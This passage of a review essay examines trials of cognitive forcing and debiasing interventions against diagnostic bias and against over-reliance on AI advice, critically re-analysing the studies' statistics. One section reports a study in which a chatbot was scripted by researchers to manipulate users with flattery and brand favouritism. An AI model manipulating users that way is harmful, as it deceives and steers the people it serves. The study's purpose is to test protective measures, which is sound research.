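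The training also supplied tools for diagnosing bipolar disorder, so it is unclear how much of this success came from learning about bias. These tools included a symptom checklist, a mnemonic for the symptoms of mania and a method for calculating the probability of bipolar disorder. The largest of the four effects was on the vignette that asked for such a probability. The recommended calculation starts from a rate of 6% among children at outpatient clinics, which is odds of about 0.064. A relative with bipolar disorder multiplies the odds by 2.5, and the boy's questionnaire score multiplies them by 2.3. The result is odds of about 0.37, or a probability of 27%. Untrained professionals guessed 46% on average and trained ones 34%. Jenkins and Youngstrom counted any answer more than five percentage points from 27% as an error, so this vignette partly tested whether people could use a method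 that only the trained group had just learned.

The training had its smallest effect on the vignette with classic symptoms of mania, which 61% of the trained professionals and 82% of the controls got wrong. Participants took the test straight after the training, and another 107 people opened the study's website but did not take part. The trial shows that a short course on a disorder and its pitfalls can improve diagnosis of that disorder on the same day. It is unknown whether the lesson on bias would have helped without the checklist, the mnemonic and the arithmetic.

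### Teaching what tells diseases apart

If errors come from missing knowledge, teaching doctors about diseases should protect them from bias even when nobody mentions bias to them. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues tested this with 91 second-year internal medicine residents in eight Brazilian teaching hospitals (*‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, 2020).

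Each resident spent up to two hours on vignettes about either diseases that cause jaundice or diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea. For each case, the resident listed the findings for and against each possible diagnosis, and the expected findings that were absent. The resident then picked out the features that distinguished the diseases and compared the answers with tables completed by experts.

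A week later, the researchers tried to mislead the residents with what looked like a separate study. Each resident judged how likely a stated diagnosis was in several cases, including one of either viral hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease. The residents then diagnosed six new vignettes. Three resembled hepatitis and three resembled inflammatory bowel disease, but none of the patients had either disease. The researchers expected residents who had just seen the hepatitis case to misdiagnose the jaundiced patients with hepatitis.

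On the cases designed to suggest a misleading diagnosis, residents who had studied the relevant diseases scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other residents scored 0.24 and gave the misleading diagnosis twice as often. The two groups did about equally well on the remaining cases (0.36 and 0.41), so the exercise hadn't made its participants better at diagnosis in general.

Residents in this trial's control group had done the same exercise, comparing alternatives just as carefully, but on the other group of diseases. If they had acquired a general habit of checking, it should have protected them on the new cases too. It didn't, which suggests that knowledge of particular diseases helped the prepared residents. Mamede and colleagues did not include a group that learned about bias, however, so the trial can't show that teaching about diseases works better than bias training. Even the prepared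 residents got most of these difficult cases wrong, and nobody tested them again after the first week.

The equivalent for a clinician who uses AI would be learning which features distinguish a real aneurysm from the normal vessels that a program tends to mistake for one. This teaching is narrower and takes more work than a lecture on automation bias, and a hospital would have to repeat it for each task.

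### Prompts during diagnosis

In structured reflection, a doctor goes back over the findings of a case in a set order before settling on a diagnosis. Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010) tested it with 36 internal medicine residents in Rotterdam in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*. The residents first evaluated the diagnoses in six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier cases but had different diagnoses. Finally, they used structured reflection to diagnose those four again.

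The second-year residents showed the expected bias, scoring 1.55 out of 4 on cases that resembled earlier ones and 2.19 on the others. Reflection raised their score on the similar cases to 2.03. First-year residents showed the opposite pattern, scoring 2.03 on the similar cases and 1.42 on the others, and reflection raised their score on the similar cases to 2.31. Since they improved without having shown the bias that reflection was meant to correct, part of the benefit may have come simply from looking at the case twice. The experiment could not test this explanation because it had no group that took a second look without instructions.

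*Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* (Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues, 2016) overstates this result. It reports the scores of 2.03 and 2.31 as odds ratios, which would mean that reflection more than doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis, but they are average scores out of 4. If one treats the scores as proportions of correct answers, the odds rose by a factor of about 1.6 for second-year residents and 1.3 for first-years.

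In an editorial published with the trial, Stephen Pauker and John Wong objected that the researchers had not considered the extra time that reflection takes, and said that doctors would have to use it selectively, according to Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010). Nobody had explained how a doctor would know when to reflect. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias*, a scoping review, cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which availability bias led residents to misdiagnose cases of dengue fever, and reflection could not always correct the errors.

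*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) describes SLOW, an on-screen checklist that closely fits the definition of a cognitive forcing function. Doctors and medical students had to complete it after each of ten online cases before they could go on to the next. The four letters stood for prompts to consider whether participants were sure, what was lacking or needed linking, whether the opposite might be true, and what the worst-case scenario was. A control group answered the same cases without the checklist.

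The SLOW group got an average of 2.8 cases right and the control group 3.1. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.94 fewer correct cases to 0.45 more, which at face value rules out the gain of about one case in ten that O'Sullivan and Schofield had hoped for. But about three-quarters of the 300 recruits dropped out or gave unusable answers, and the paper gives the number of participants in the final analysis as 74, 76 and 78 in different places, well short of the planned 168. Some cases were also so hard that neither group had much chance of solving them. Only one person solved the case on base-rate neglect, the error of ignoring how common a disease is.

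People using the tool took about 24.5 minutes over the ten cases and the control group about 22.7, a difference of 11 seconds per case that could easily be due to chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield suspected that participants had clicked through the prompts. In a separate set of interviews, 20 doctors and students thought aloud as they worked through the cases, most of them with the tool. They liked it, and some made safer plans after using it even when their first diagnosis was wrong. They may well have taken the prompts more seriously than the anonymous online volunteers did because an interviewer was sitting beside them. If a hospital asked its staff whether such a screen was useful, they could say yes even though error rates hadn't changed.

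Trials suggest that a checklist's content affects whether it helps. *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, a systematic review by Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues (2016), describes a Japanese study that tested two kinds of checklist with medical students. A checklist of possible diagnoses improved accuracy over intuitive diagnosis, but a checklist about biases did not. *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*, by Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues, made a similar comparison using electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Hartigan and colleagues report that the bias checklist had no overall effect on errors among residents and cardiology fellows. In another study from the review by Lambe and colleagues, a checklist helped only the participants who could look at the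 case again. A list of diseases seems easier to act on than a reminder to beware of bias, because a doctor can compare the diseases with the patient.

### Does forcing beat education?

Buçinca and colleagues cite two sources for the claim that forcing functions improve diagnostic accuracy more than education does. One of them, the McMaster trial, compared a seminar with private study and included no forcing function, so it can support only the half of the claim about education, by showing that one form of it failed.

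The other source is the review by Lambe and colleagues, which covers 28 studies with 2,732 participants. It sorts them by type of intervention.

| Intervention | Studies | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 6 | Gains on tests of knowledge and thinking style; no effect in the three that measured accuracy, use of mental shortcuts or spotting of errors |
| Checklists | 4 | Mixed |
| Forcing strategies applied during a case | 3 | Improved accuracy in all three |
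| Guided reflection | 5 | Some improvement in all five, in one case only on complex cases |
| General instructions on how to reason | 7 | No significant difference in five |

Three other studies fitted none of these groups. Lambe and colleagues noted that teaching forcing strategies had no effect, but telling people to use a specific one while diagnosing a case did. They added that there were too few studies for strong conclusions. The teaching study is almost certainly the McMaster seminar or its pilot, since Sherbino and colleagues knew of no other experiment on such a programme in 2014. If so, the two sources that Buçinca and colleagues cite rest partly on the same evidence.

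The claim is based on comparing the results of separate studies, which differed in much more than the remedy they tested. Neither source describes a trial that assigned some clinicians to a course and others to a forced step and then compared their errors, though such a trial may exist.

The trials used different comparisons. The McMaster students were compared with classmates who were trying to get the right answer in their usual way. Several studies of forcing and reflection compared careful thought with an instruction to go by first impressions. A doctor told to answer quickly may do worse than usual, which makes the forced step look more helpful than it would be in a clinic.

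The studies also differed in when they tested people. A prompt during a case has to work for only a few minutes, but Sherbino and colleagues tested their students after more than three weeks. The trials described above vary in both respects:

| Trial | Compared with | Time from remedy to test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherbino and colleagues: seminar on bias | Private study | More than 3 weeks | No difference |
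| Jenkins and Youngstrom: bias lesson and diagnostic tools | Presentation on the disorder alone | Same session | Fewer errors |
| Mamede and colleagues (2020): features that separate diseases | Same exercise on other diseases | 1 week | Higher accuracy where bias was induced |
| Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010): reflection | The same residents' quick answers | None | Higher accuracy |
| O’Sullivan and Schofield: SLOW checklist | Same cases without it | None | No difference |

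Two of the three educational trials in the table succeeded, as did one of the two that used prompts. The table doesn't show that either approach works better. All five trials had appeared by the time Buçinca and colleagues published their paper.

The successful prompts in the review all set a specific task, such as naming an alternative diagnosis or listing the evidence against the current one. Timing alone does not explain their success, because the seven studies of general instructions also intervened at the moment of decision, and most found no effect. Lambe and colleagues suggest that such instructions amount to little more than telling people to think harder.

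One study in the review comes close to a direct comparison. Practising doctors in Israel diagnosed cases that contained a misleading detail. Warning them to watch for such details had no effect on their accuracy, but having them reconsider the diagnosis with the detail removed improved it significantly. A warning is a much weaker intervention than a course, so this doesn't show that cognitive forcing works better than education. It does show that a specific task can improve accuracy when a warning doesn't, among similar doctors and cases. With AI advice, the corresponding step might be to reconsider the case as if the AI had given no advice.

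The review by Lambe and colleagues found only modest evidence for recommending cognitive forcing and guided reflection to educators. It notes that two researchers had contributed to four of the five reflection studies, that only one of the 28 studies took place in a hospital, and that only one followed participants for more than four weeks. An entry on AHRQ PSNet describes the review less carefully, saying it found that both strategies "consistently improved cognition", and suggests wider use.

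When Mamede and colleagues presented their own trial in 2020, they made a claim similar to that of Buçinca and colleagues. They wrote that all earlier successes had come from instructing physicians during diagnosis, and that interventions given beforehand had shown no effect on errors. Jenkins and Youngstrom's trial is a counterexample, although a defender of the claim could argue that its trained professionals succeeded because of the diagnostic tools. That argument fits Mamede's view that knowledge protects doctors, but it doesn't support the view that cognitive forcing works better than education.

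Later reviews make the contrast between the two remedies harder to maintain, partly because they classify interventions differently. Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, reviewed 44 studies with 4,380 participants. They could combine results only for guided reflection, which had an effect size of 0.38 (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). If this is measured in standard deviations, as such figures usually are, an average doctor who reflected would do better than about 65% of doctors who did not. They judged that the effectiveness of most other strategies was unknown. But Prakash and colleagues count practice in reflection as an educational intervention, while Lambe and colleagues count guided reflection as a workplace intervention. The strongest evidence in the field can therefore support either remedy, depending on how the studies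 are classified.

Earlier estimates had mixed tools for the workplace with tools for education, so Staal, Hooftman, Gunput and colleagues (2022) looked at workplace tools alone in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*. Across 26 studies, they estimated small improvements in diagnostic accuracy. This is probably the best single estimate of what prompts achieve in ordinary diagnosis, and it is much less impressive than the claim that reached the AI literature.

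There is even less evidence from surgery. Aylmore, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings*, found 21 studies of bias among surgeons, only two of which reported on reducing it. In one, neurosurgeons who completed eight weeks of mindfulness training made fewer errors on a test of whether they noticed unexpected things, but the test didn't measure errors in operations.

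### From a misleading case to a misleading adviser

In these trials, the wrong idea came from the case or from the clinician's own memory. A resident thought of hepatitis because she had just seen it, or a student stopped looking after finding the broken bone because it was the most obvious thing on the X-ray. An AI system instead gives the clinician a specific answer about the patient, often with a confidence score, and that answer is usually right.

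That difference could reverse the effect of a prompt to think again. The prompts in these trials were designed for people whose first answer was wrong, whereas over-reliance begins with a first answer that was right. Suppose a radiologist correctly thinks a finding is harmless, the AI labels it cancer, and she then sees the prompt "What else could this be?" The prompt could push her toward the AI's mistake by making her doubt her own answer, or help her by making her doubt the AI's. The diagnostic trials don't show which is more likely, because none of them had a second opinion on the screen.

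The choice of cases can also make a prompt look more useful than it would be in everyday practice. O'Sullivan and Schofield's cases were designed to mislead, and participants got about 70% of them wrong. Suppose a prompt led people to correct a quarter of their wrong answers and to change 5% of their right answers to wrong ones. Among 100 answers of which 70 were wrong, it would correct 17.5 and spoil 1.5, a net gain of 16. In everyday practice, where perhaps 10 of 100 diagnoses are wrong, it would correct 2.5 and spoil 4.5, a net loss of 2. The two false-positive cases in the McMaster trial were a rare attempt to measure this kind of harm.

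The memory of a recent hepatitis patient, like the irrelevant primes in the psychology experiments, deserves almost no weight in the next diagnosis, but AI advice usually deserves some. A trial without an adviser can't measure the harm done when clinicians give good advice too little weight.

Two experiments come closer to AI use because the misleading information came from an outside source. Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues (2014), in *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, had 38 internal medicine residents read a Wikipedia entry about one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what seemed to be an unrelated study, the residents diagnosed cases that superficially resembled one of the two diseases. They scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that looked like the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases that looked like the other one. The entry misled them,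 but it wasn't advice about any of the patients.

In the other experiment, which Aylmore and colleagues describe, orthopaedic surgeons worked through cases that came with an incorrect diagnosis from the referring doctor. The researchers found confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports an existing belief, in 26.3% of the surgeons' initial diagnoses and 19.5% of their final ones. Working through the case therefore reduced the rate by only about a quarter. An incorrect referral diagnosis is the closest equivalent in ordinary medicine to a wrong suggestion from an AI, though a surgeon can telephone the referring doctor and ask what the evidence was.

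## Forcing functions in human-computer interaction experiments

Most experiments that test whether a forced step protects people from an AI's mistakes come from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Most of their participants are people who do paid tasks online. Buçinca and colleagues published the founding experiment in 2021.

### The food experiment

Buçinca and colleagues wanted a task that ordinary people could do, because judges and doctors are hard to recruit. They showed photographs of meals to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. For each meal, the worker had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. Each choice came from a list of about ten options, so someone guessing at random would find the right ingredient about 10% of the time and get the whole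 swap right about 1% of the time.

A simulated AI gave correct advice about which ingredient to replace in 75% of meals. In the others, it failed to recognise the starchiest ingredient and recommended replacing the next starchiest, which contained few carbohydrates. For a hypothetical plate of salmon, broccoli and rice, it would miss the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli. The advice included a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could catch the mistake.

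Two of the designs showed the advice immediately, with an explanation that estimated the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of four possible replacements. One of the two also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs used the same explanation, but one showed the advice only on request, one only after the participant had made a decision (the judge-first order), and one only after a 30-second wait. A sixth design had no AI.

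Each participant worked through 13 meals with each of two designs, and the AI was wrong on three of the 13 each time. Of the 260 people who took part, the researchers left out 49 who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate and 12 who had seen only exploratory designs that the paper doesn't cover. The analysis covers the other 199.

When the AI was wrong, people using the explanation designs agreed with its choice of ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the forcing designs. Correct choices were more common with the forcing designs (27%) than with the explanation designs (8%), but people with no AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the same meals. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points with the explanation designs and 22 with the forcing designs, so forcing removed a little under half of the harm.

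Results for the whole swap were much worse in every group. Correct swaps rose from 3% to 9%, compared with 18% without AI. A swap counted as correct only if the replacement ranked first on a formula that combined carbohydrate reduction with flavour similarity, which the researchers calculated from a database of flavour molecules. People who noticed that the AI had missed the rice still had to guess which of ten substitutes ranked first, and the AI's estimates didn't help because they were for broccoli substitutes. The choice of which ingredient to replace is therefore a better test of whether people noticed the AI's error.

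### Fewer AI errors but no more correct answers

Accuracy over all the meals, including those with right advice, was no higher with forcing, although Buçinca and colleagues had predicted it would be. Users of the forcing designs chose the right ingredient 57% of the time and got the whole swap right 33% of the time, compared with 56% and 35% for users of the explanation designs.

If people were correct on 56% of all meals and on 8% of the quarter of meals with wrong advice, they must have been correct on roughly 72% of the meals with right advice. The same calculation gives estimates of about 67% for the forcing designs and 40% for people without AI.

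| Correct choice of ingredient | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals with wrong advice | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals with right advice (estimated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

On both kinds of meal, forcing moved people's results part of the way back towards those of people working without AI. Hiding some of the suggestions at random would also do that. Hiding 46% of them would have produced the same gain on the meals with wrong advice, but it would have cut accuracy on the other meals from 72% to about 57%, and accuracy over all meals to about 50%. With forcing, accuracy over all meals stayed at 57%. Participants therefore seem to have become somewhat better at telling bad advice from good, as well as less inclined to follow advice.

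That may still not be enough to make forcing worthwhile. On these figures, forcing led to 19 more correct answers per 100 wrong suggestions and 5 fewer per 100 right ones. By the break-even rule given earlier, it would prevent more errors than it caused only if the AI were right less than about 79% of the time, and this AI was right 75% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same behaviour would add between two and three errors per 100 meals. The five-point loss is uncertain, because each average has a standard error of two or three points. If the true loss were zero, forcing would help at any level of accuracy. Both groups would have done better by accepting every suggestion, which would have given them the right ingredient in 75% of meals.

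### No winner among the three designs

A hospital can't use the experiment to choose among the three forcing designs, because none differed significantly from the others on any measure. The data included only 663 decisions made after wrong advice, or about 130 for each of the five designs with AI, so a fairly large difference between, say, judging first and waiting 30 seconds could have gone undetected. Researchers have since tested the judge-first order separately with clinicians.

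The designs may also have worked for different reasons. Someone who has to press a button to see the AI's advice, and doesn't press it, never sees a wrong suggestion. This protects them just as having no AI would, whether or not the button made them think.

Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, but the average ratings support this only weakly. On a five-point scale, trust in the AI averaged 3.91 for the explanation designs and 3.72 for the forcing designs, and willingness to use the system often averaged 3.78 and 3.62, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but they did not find the task more difficult with them.

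The evidence for the trade-off is correlational. People who reported trusting the system more, or liking it more, did worse when its advice was wrong. That could easily be true even if every design were equally popular, because people who trust an AI tend to follow its mistakes. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* nevertheless reports Buçinca's view that participants disliked the interventions. Another commentator in the article, Riva, expects professionals in fields such as healthcare to tolerate such interventions more readily than consumers, who usually abandon systems that demand mental effort.

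### Making people supply part of the reasoning

The food experiment changed the timing of the advice but left people to decide what to think about. Two later studies tried to direct participants' thinking.

One approach is to leave gaps in the AI's explanation for the user to fill. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people received suggested answers with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. The 264 participants in the first experiment looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. The 210 in the second corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

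Withholding part of the explanation thus protected people less than showing all of it. This fits the view that people check advice when checking takes little effort, since a full explanation presumably left them less work. The result doesn't contradict the food experiment, because the forcing designs there delayed a complete explanation or made it optional but never shortened it.

The other approach is to ask the user a question. AI systems that write documents often show the user a plan first, which gives the user a chance to catch a misunderstanding. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people in Britain and the United States five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. GPT-4o had produced a plan and a draft for each. Three of the five plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps)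 that carried over into the draft.

Participants rated whether the work was ready to use, answered a question about the plan, rated the work again and wrote comments on it. The question depended on their group:

- The assumptions group picked a step in the plan and identified what the AI had taken for granted in it.
- The what-if group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
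- A third group answered both questions.
- The control group just clicked a button to proceed.

Ghosh and colleagues counted it as over-reliance when someone accepted work that contained an error, and they conclude that the assumptions question reduced over-reliance most effectively. Over-reliance was lowest in the group that got this question and highest in the what-if group, a significant difference, but no group differed significantly from the control group. The results suggest that the assumptions question works better than the what-if question, but they don't show that either works better than no question.

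The paper's two analyses also contradict each other. In the unadjusted results, the assumptions group was the most accurate and the what-if group the least. The second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, reverses that order, with accuracy at 33% in the assumptions group, 52% in the control group and 58% in the what-if group. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent. As published, the adjusted figures are evidence against the assumptions question. The most likely explanation may be that right and wrong answers were swapped in the adjusted analysis, because it also shows people doing better on the jobs with planted errors, whereas the unadjusted results show them doing worse. If so, the adjusted figures would be 67% for the assumptions group and 48% for the control group, which would be good evidence that the assumptions question helps.

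Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either one alone, but the pair did not detectably reduce over-reliance. People who used the SLOW checklist also liked it but did not diagnose any better.

### Pausing only the trusting user

Forcing a step in every case wastes the time of people who would have been careful anyway. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore tried pausing people only when their trust in the AI was high.

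Their participants worked through 30 problems in the judge-first order. After each final answer, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. A preliminary study, in which 20 doctors diagnosed synthetic patients, suggested that these ratings could predict when doctors would wrongly accept or reject the AI's advice. When their trust was high, the doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. These percentages cover only the cases in which a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's.

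Srinivasan and Thomason tested pauses on laypeople, however, not doctors. The doctors received explanations, and the paper's main figures (up to 38% less inappropriate reliance and 20% better accuracy) come from explanations too. The laypeople, 30 in each group, answered school science questions with help from a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time. Whenever someone's latest trust rating was above 8, the screen showed the AI's answer, asked the person to consider it carefully and blocked the final answer for 10 seconds.

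The pause reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy at those moments, although Srinivasan and Thomason plot the effect without stating its size. Their strict measure of over-reliance counts only correct answers that people gave up, because each question had two options and anyone who at first disagreed with a wrong AI was right.

Before the advice appeared, another set of participants saw a 10-second message that the AI was thinking. They saw it only when their trust was below 5. The message was meant to make them take good advice more seriously, but it had little effect. This delay was as long as the first, but participants had only a message to look at instead of an answer to examine. The 30-second wait in the food experiment also came before the advice, but participants there had not yet made a decision and could use the time to make one.

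This task also shows that people who record their own answer first can still be poor at deciding when to keep it. In sessions without any pause, participants over-relied on the AI, abandoning about 35% of their correct answers after it contradicted them. They also kept about 41% of their wrong answers when the AI was right.

It is unclear whether the trust trigger added anything, because no group had to pause on every question. The trigger would also be hard to use in a hospital. The participants learned the right answer within seconds, but a radiologist may wait days for a biopsy result. The participants also rated their trust 30 times in about 15 minutes, and a radiologist would probably not want to do this after every scan. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of past questions instead. The best of their five methods correlated at 0.51 with people's own ratings,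 and none reliably identified moments of high trust.

### When a required reply adds nothing

*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which a forced step failed but a simple warning worked. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, then had 150 people in the United States plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use manipulative tactics such as flattery and favouritism towards a brand. Participants had to make a decision after each tactic.

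The study had five groups of 30 participants. One group had no protection. Two were briefed on manipulative tactics before the conversation, and one of them also did a drafting exercise. The other two saw warnings during the conversation, and one of them had to reply in writing to each warning before continuing.

Unprotected participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings that required no reply cut this to 53.7%. Participants who had to reply did not do detectably better than those with no protection. The briefings seemed to make people better at pointing out manipulation, but briefed participants followed the recommendations about as often as the unprotected group.

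None of the diagnostic trials had compared advance teaching with a forced step in the same experiment. This experiment did so on a small scale, and neither method clearly worked. But a briefing about manipulation is much shorter than a course, and with 30 people in each group, the experiment could detect only medium-sized or larger effects. The results don't show that writing a reply made the warnings less effective. The researchers suggest that composing the reply took attention away from the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention.

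The experiment also differs from clinical practice. Participants had nothing to lose by booking a poor hotel for an imaginary trip, and the chatbot was designed to steer them, whereas an AI that misreads a scan is not designed to mislead. For medicine, the experiment is mainly a warning to designers and hospitals not to assume that adding a text box to an alert makes it more effective as well as more demanding.

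### Need for cognition

Forcing functions demand mental effort, so they might be most helpful to people who enjoy thinking hard. Psychologists measure this enjoyment with the need for cognition scale. Buçinca and colleagues used four questions from the scale to divide participants into a high-scoring half and a low-scoring half. The table shows how often each half was correct when the AI was wrong.

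| Correct when the AI was wrong | High half: explanation | High half: forcing | Low half: explanation | Low half: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Whole swap | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

Buçinca and colleagues concluded that cognitive forcing disproportionately benefited people high in need for cognition, and warned that it could widen the gap between them and people low in it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a later paper on adapting AI support to the user, repeats the finding without qualification, but the finding depends on the measure. Only the half with higher need for cognition improved significantly on the whole swap, while both halves improved significantly on the choice of ingredient, by 21 and 17 points.

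The choice of ingredient is the better test of whether people noticed the AI's error, and by that measure forcing seems to have helped both halves almost equally. After noticing the error, the high half may have been better at finding the right replacement. They were better at the task overall, completing 44% of all swaps correctly with AI help, compared with 23% in the low half.

Even the result for the whole swap is weaker than it looks. The researchers tested each half separately and found a significant gain in only one, which does not show that the gains differ. Going by the reported standard errors, the gains of nine and three points differ by only about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance.

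Enjoying thinking did not by itself protect people from following the AI's wrong advice. With the explanation designs, the half of participants who enjoyed thinking more agreed with the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the other half. The other half were no more accurate, because they made more mistakes of their own. Cognitive forcing lowered agreement to 57% among those who enjoyed thinking more and 37% among the rest, although the drop among the rest was not statistically significant.

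In the food experiment, the half of participants who enjoyed thinking more rated the forcing designs lower than the explanation designs. Their trust was 3.56 with forcing and 3.89 with explanations, and their willingness to use the system often was 3.44 and 3.75. The other half's ratings did not differ significantly. These results count against the hope that doctors will accept forcing because they enjoy thinking. Communications of the ACM raises that hope because people with a greater tendency to reason benefited most.

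Later studies have not settled who benefits. De Jong and colleagues found that people high in need for cognition gained more from AI explanations. In the writing study by Ghosh and colleagues, the statistical model of accuracy did not fit significantly better when the effect of the questions could vary with need for cognition and other personal characteristics. That result would hold even if the model has right and wrong answers reversed.

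An experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, published in *Scientific Reports*, is closer to medicine. People made decisions about mental health emergencies with help from a biased AI. *AI Watchdog* cites the experiment as a case in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias in people's decisions.

Bias of this kind may be harder to catch than the errors in the food experiment, where the missing rice was visible in the photograph. If an AI system overestimates the risk posed by one group of patients, each suggestion can look reasonable on its own. The pattern appears only across many patients, but a forcing function makes the clinician think harder about one patient at a time.

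## Trials in which clinicians judge before seeing the AI

Since the food experiment, researchers have compared the judge-first and AI-first orders with people who diagnose for a living.

In an early comparison, *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for abnormalities on X-rays with help from an AI. The radiologists saw the AI's findings either at the start or after recording a provisional answer. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first did not slow them down.

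A hospital that wanted to adopt the judge-first order would also need to know how it affects the number of correct answers.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

A doctor's independent opinion should be most valuable when the AI is malfunctioning. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) staged such a malfunction in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 people with more experience, though the paper calls them all physicians.

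Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds through headphones while viewing a picture of the sound on a laptop, and classified each as normal or abnormal. The instructions described the AI as 96% accurate, a figure based on published results for a real system. The researchers wrote the advice themselves. It was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

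Half of the participants saw the AI's verdict just before they heard each recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence in it before seeing the verdict. They could then replay the recording and change their answer. Schlicker and colleagues predicted that participants who judged first would be better at detecting and overriding wrong advice.

The prediction failed. Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block of ten cases to 58% in the last, and there was no overall difference between the groups. In the last block, the judge-first group scored 52.1% and the AI-first group 64.6%. Since the AI was wrong every time and there were only two possible answers, the judge-first group must have ended up agreeing with wrong advice in 47.9% of cases and the AI-first group in 35.4%.

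The gap between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks, but the main paper gives no separate test for the last block. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the gap of 12.5 percentage points in that block has a standard error of about seven points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about two points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. This is fairly good evidence that judging first did not help people when the AI was failing, but only weak evidence that it made them perform worse.

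The judge-first group's initial answers measure unaided skill, and their accuracy did not change significantly over the 40 recordings. Participants could still hear the difference between normal and abnormal hearts in the last block, but many of them showed over-reliance in the strict sense by giving up correct answers after seeing the AI's verdict.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for human oversight. A person working with an AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person would alone. When the AI was right 90% of the time, participants who used it scored 81%, worse than the AI alone. When it was right 60% of the time or less, they did better than the AI but worse than unaided participants.

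### Doubting oneself before the machine

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline, ten in the AI-first group and eight in the judge-first group. The judge-first participants were not noticeably better at spotting the decline, even though they had compared their own answer with the AI's 40 times.

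Schlicker and colleagues think participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the judge-first group, confidence in the initial answers had fallen significantly by the third block, although those answers were as accurate as before. Trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth block. The researchers suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to overrate the AI and question their own judgement. They describe this explanation as exploratory, and the experiment can't confirm it because every participant saw the same figure.

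To see why self-doubt would have been reasonable, suppose a doctor judges 75% of heart sounds correctly and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements per 10 recordings | Share of disagreements in which the doctor is right |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as stated) | 2.7 | 11% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 25% |
| 60% | 4.5 | 67% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 75% |
| 0% | 7.5 | 100% |

If a clinician believes the stated figure, she should side with the AI in nearly every disagreement. Judging first shows her how often she and the AI disagree, but not who is wrong. Four or five disagreements in ten recordings could mean that the AI is failing, that the recordings have become harder or that she is performing worse than usual. Participants weren't given the right answers, so they couldn't check.

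A hospital could learn more from those disagreements than any one doctor could. If software logged the first judgements of 50 doctors, a rise in disagreement from 30% to 45% would stand out, and someone could investigate. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction, because they can monitor a system across many patients.

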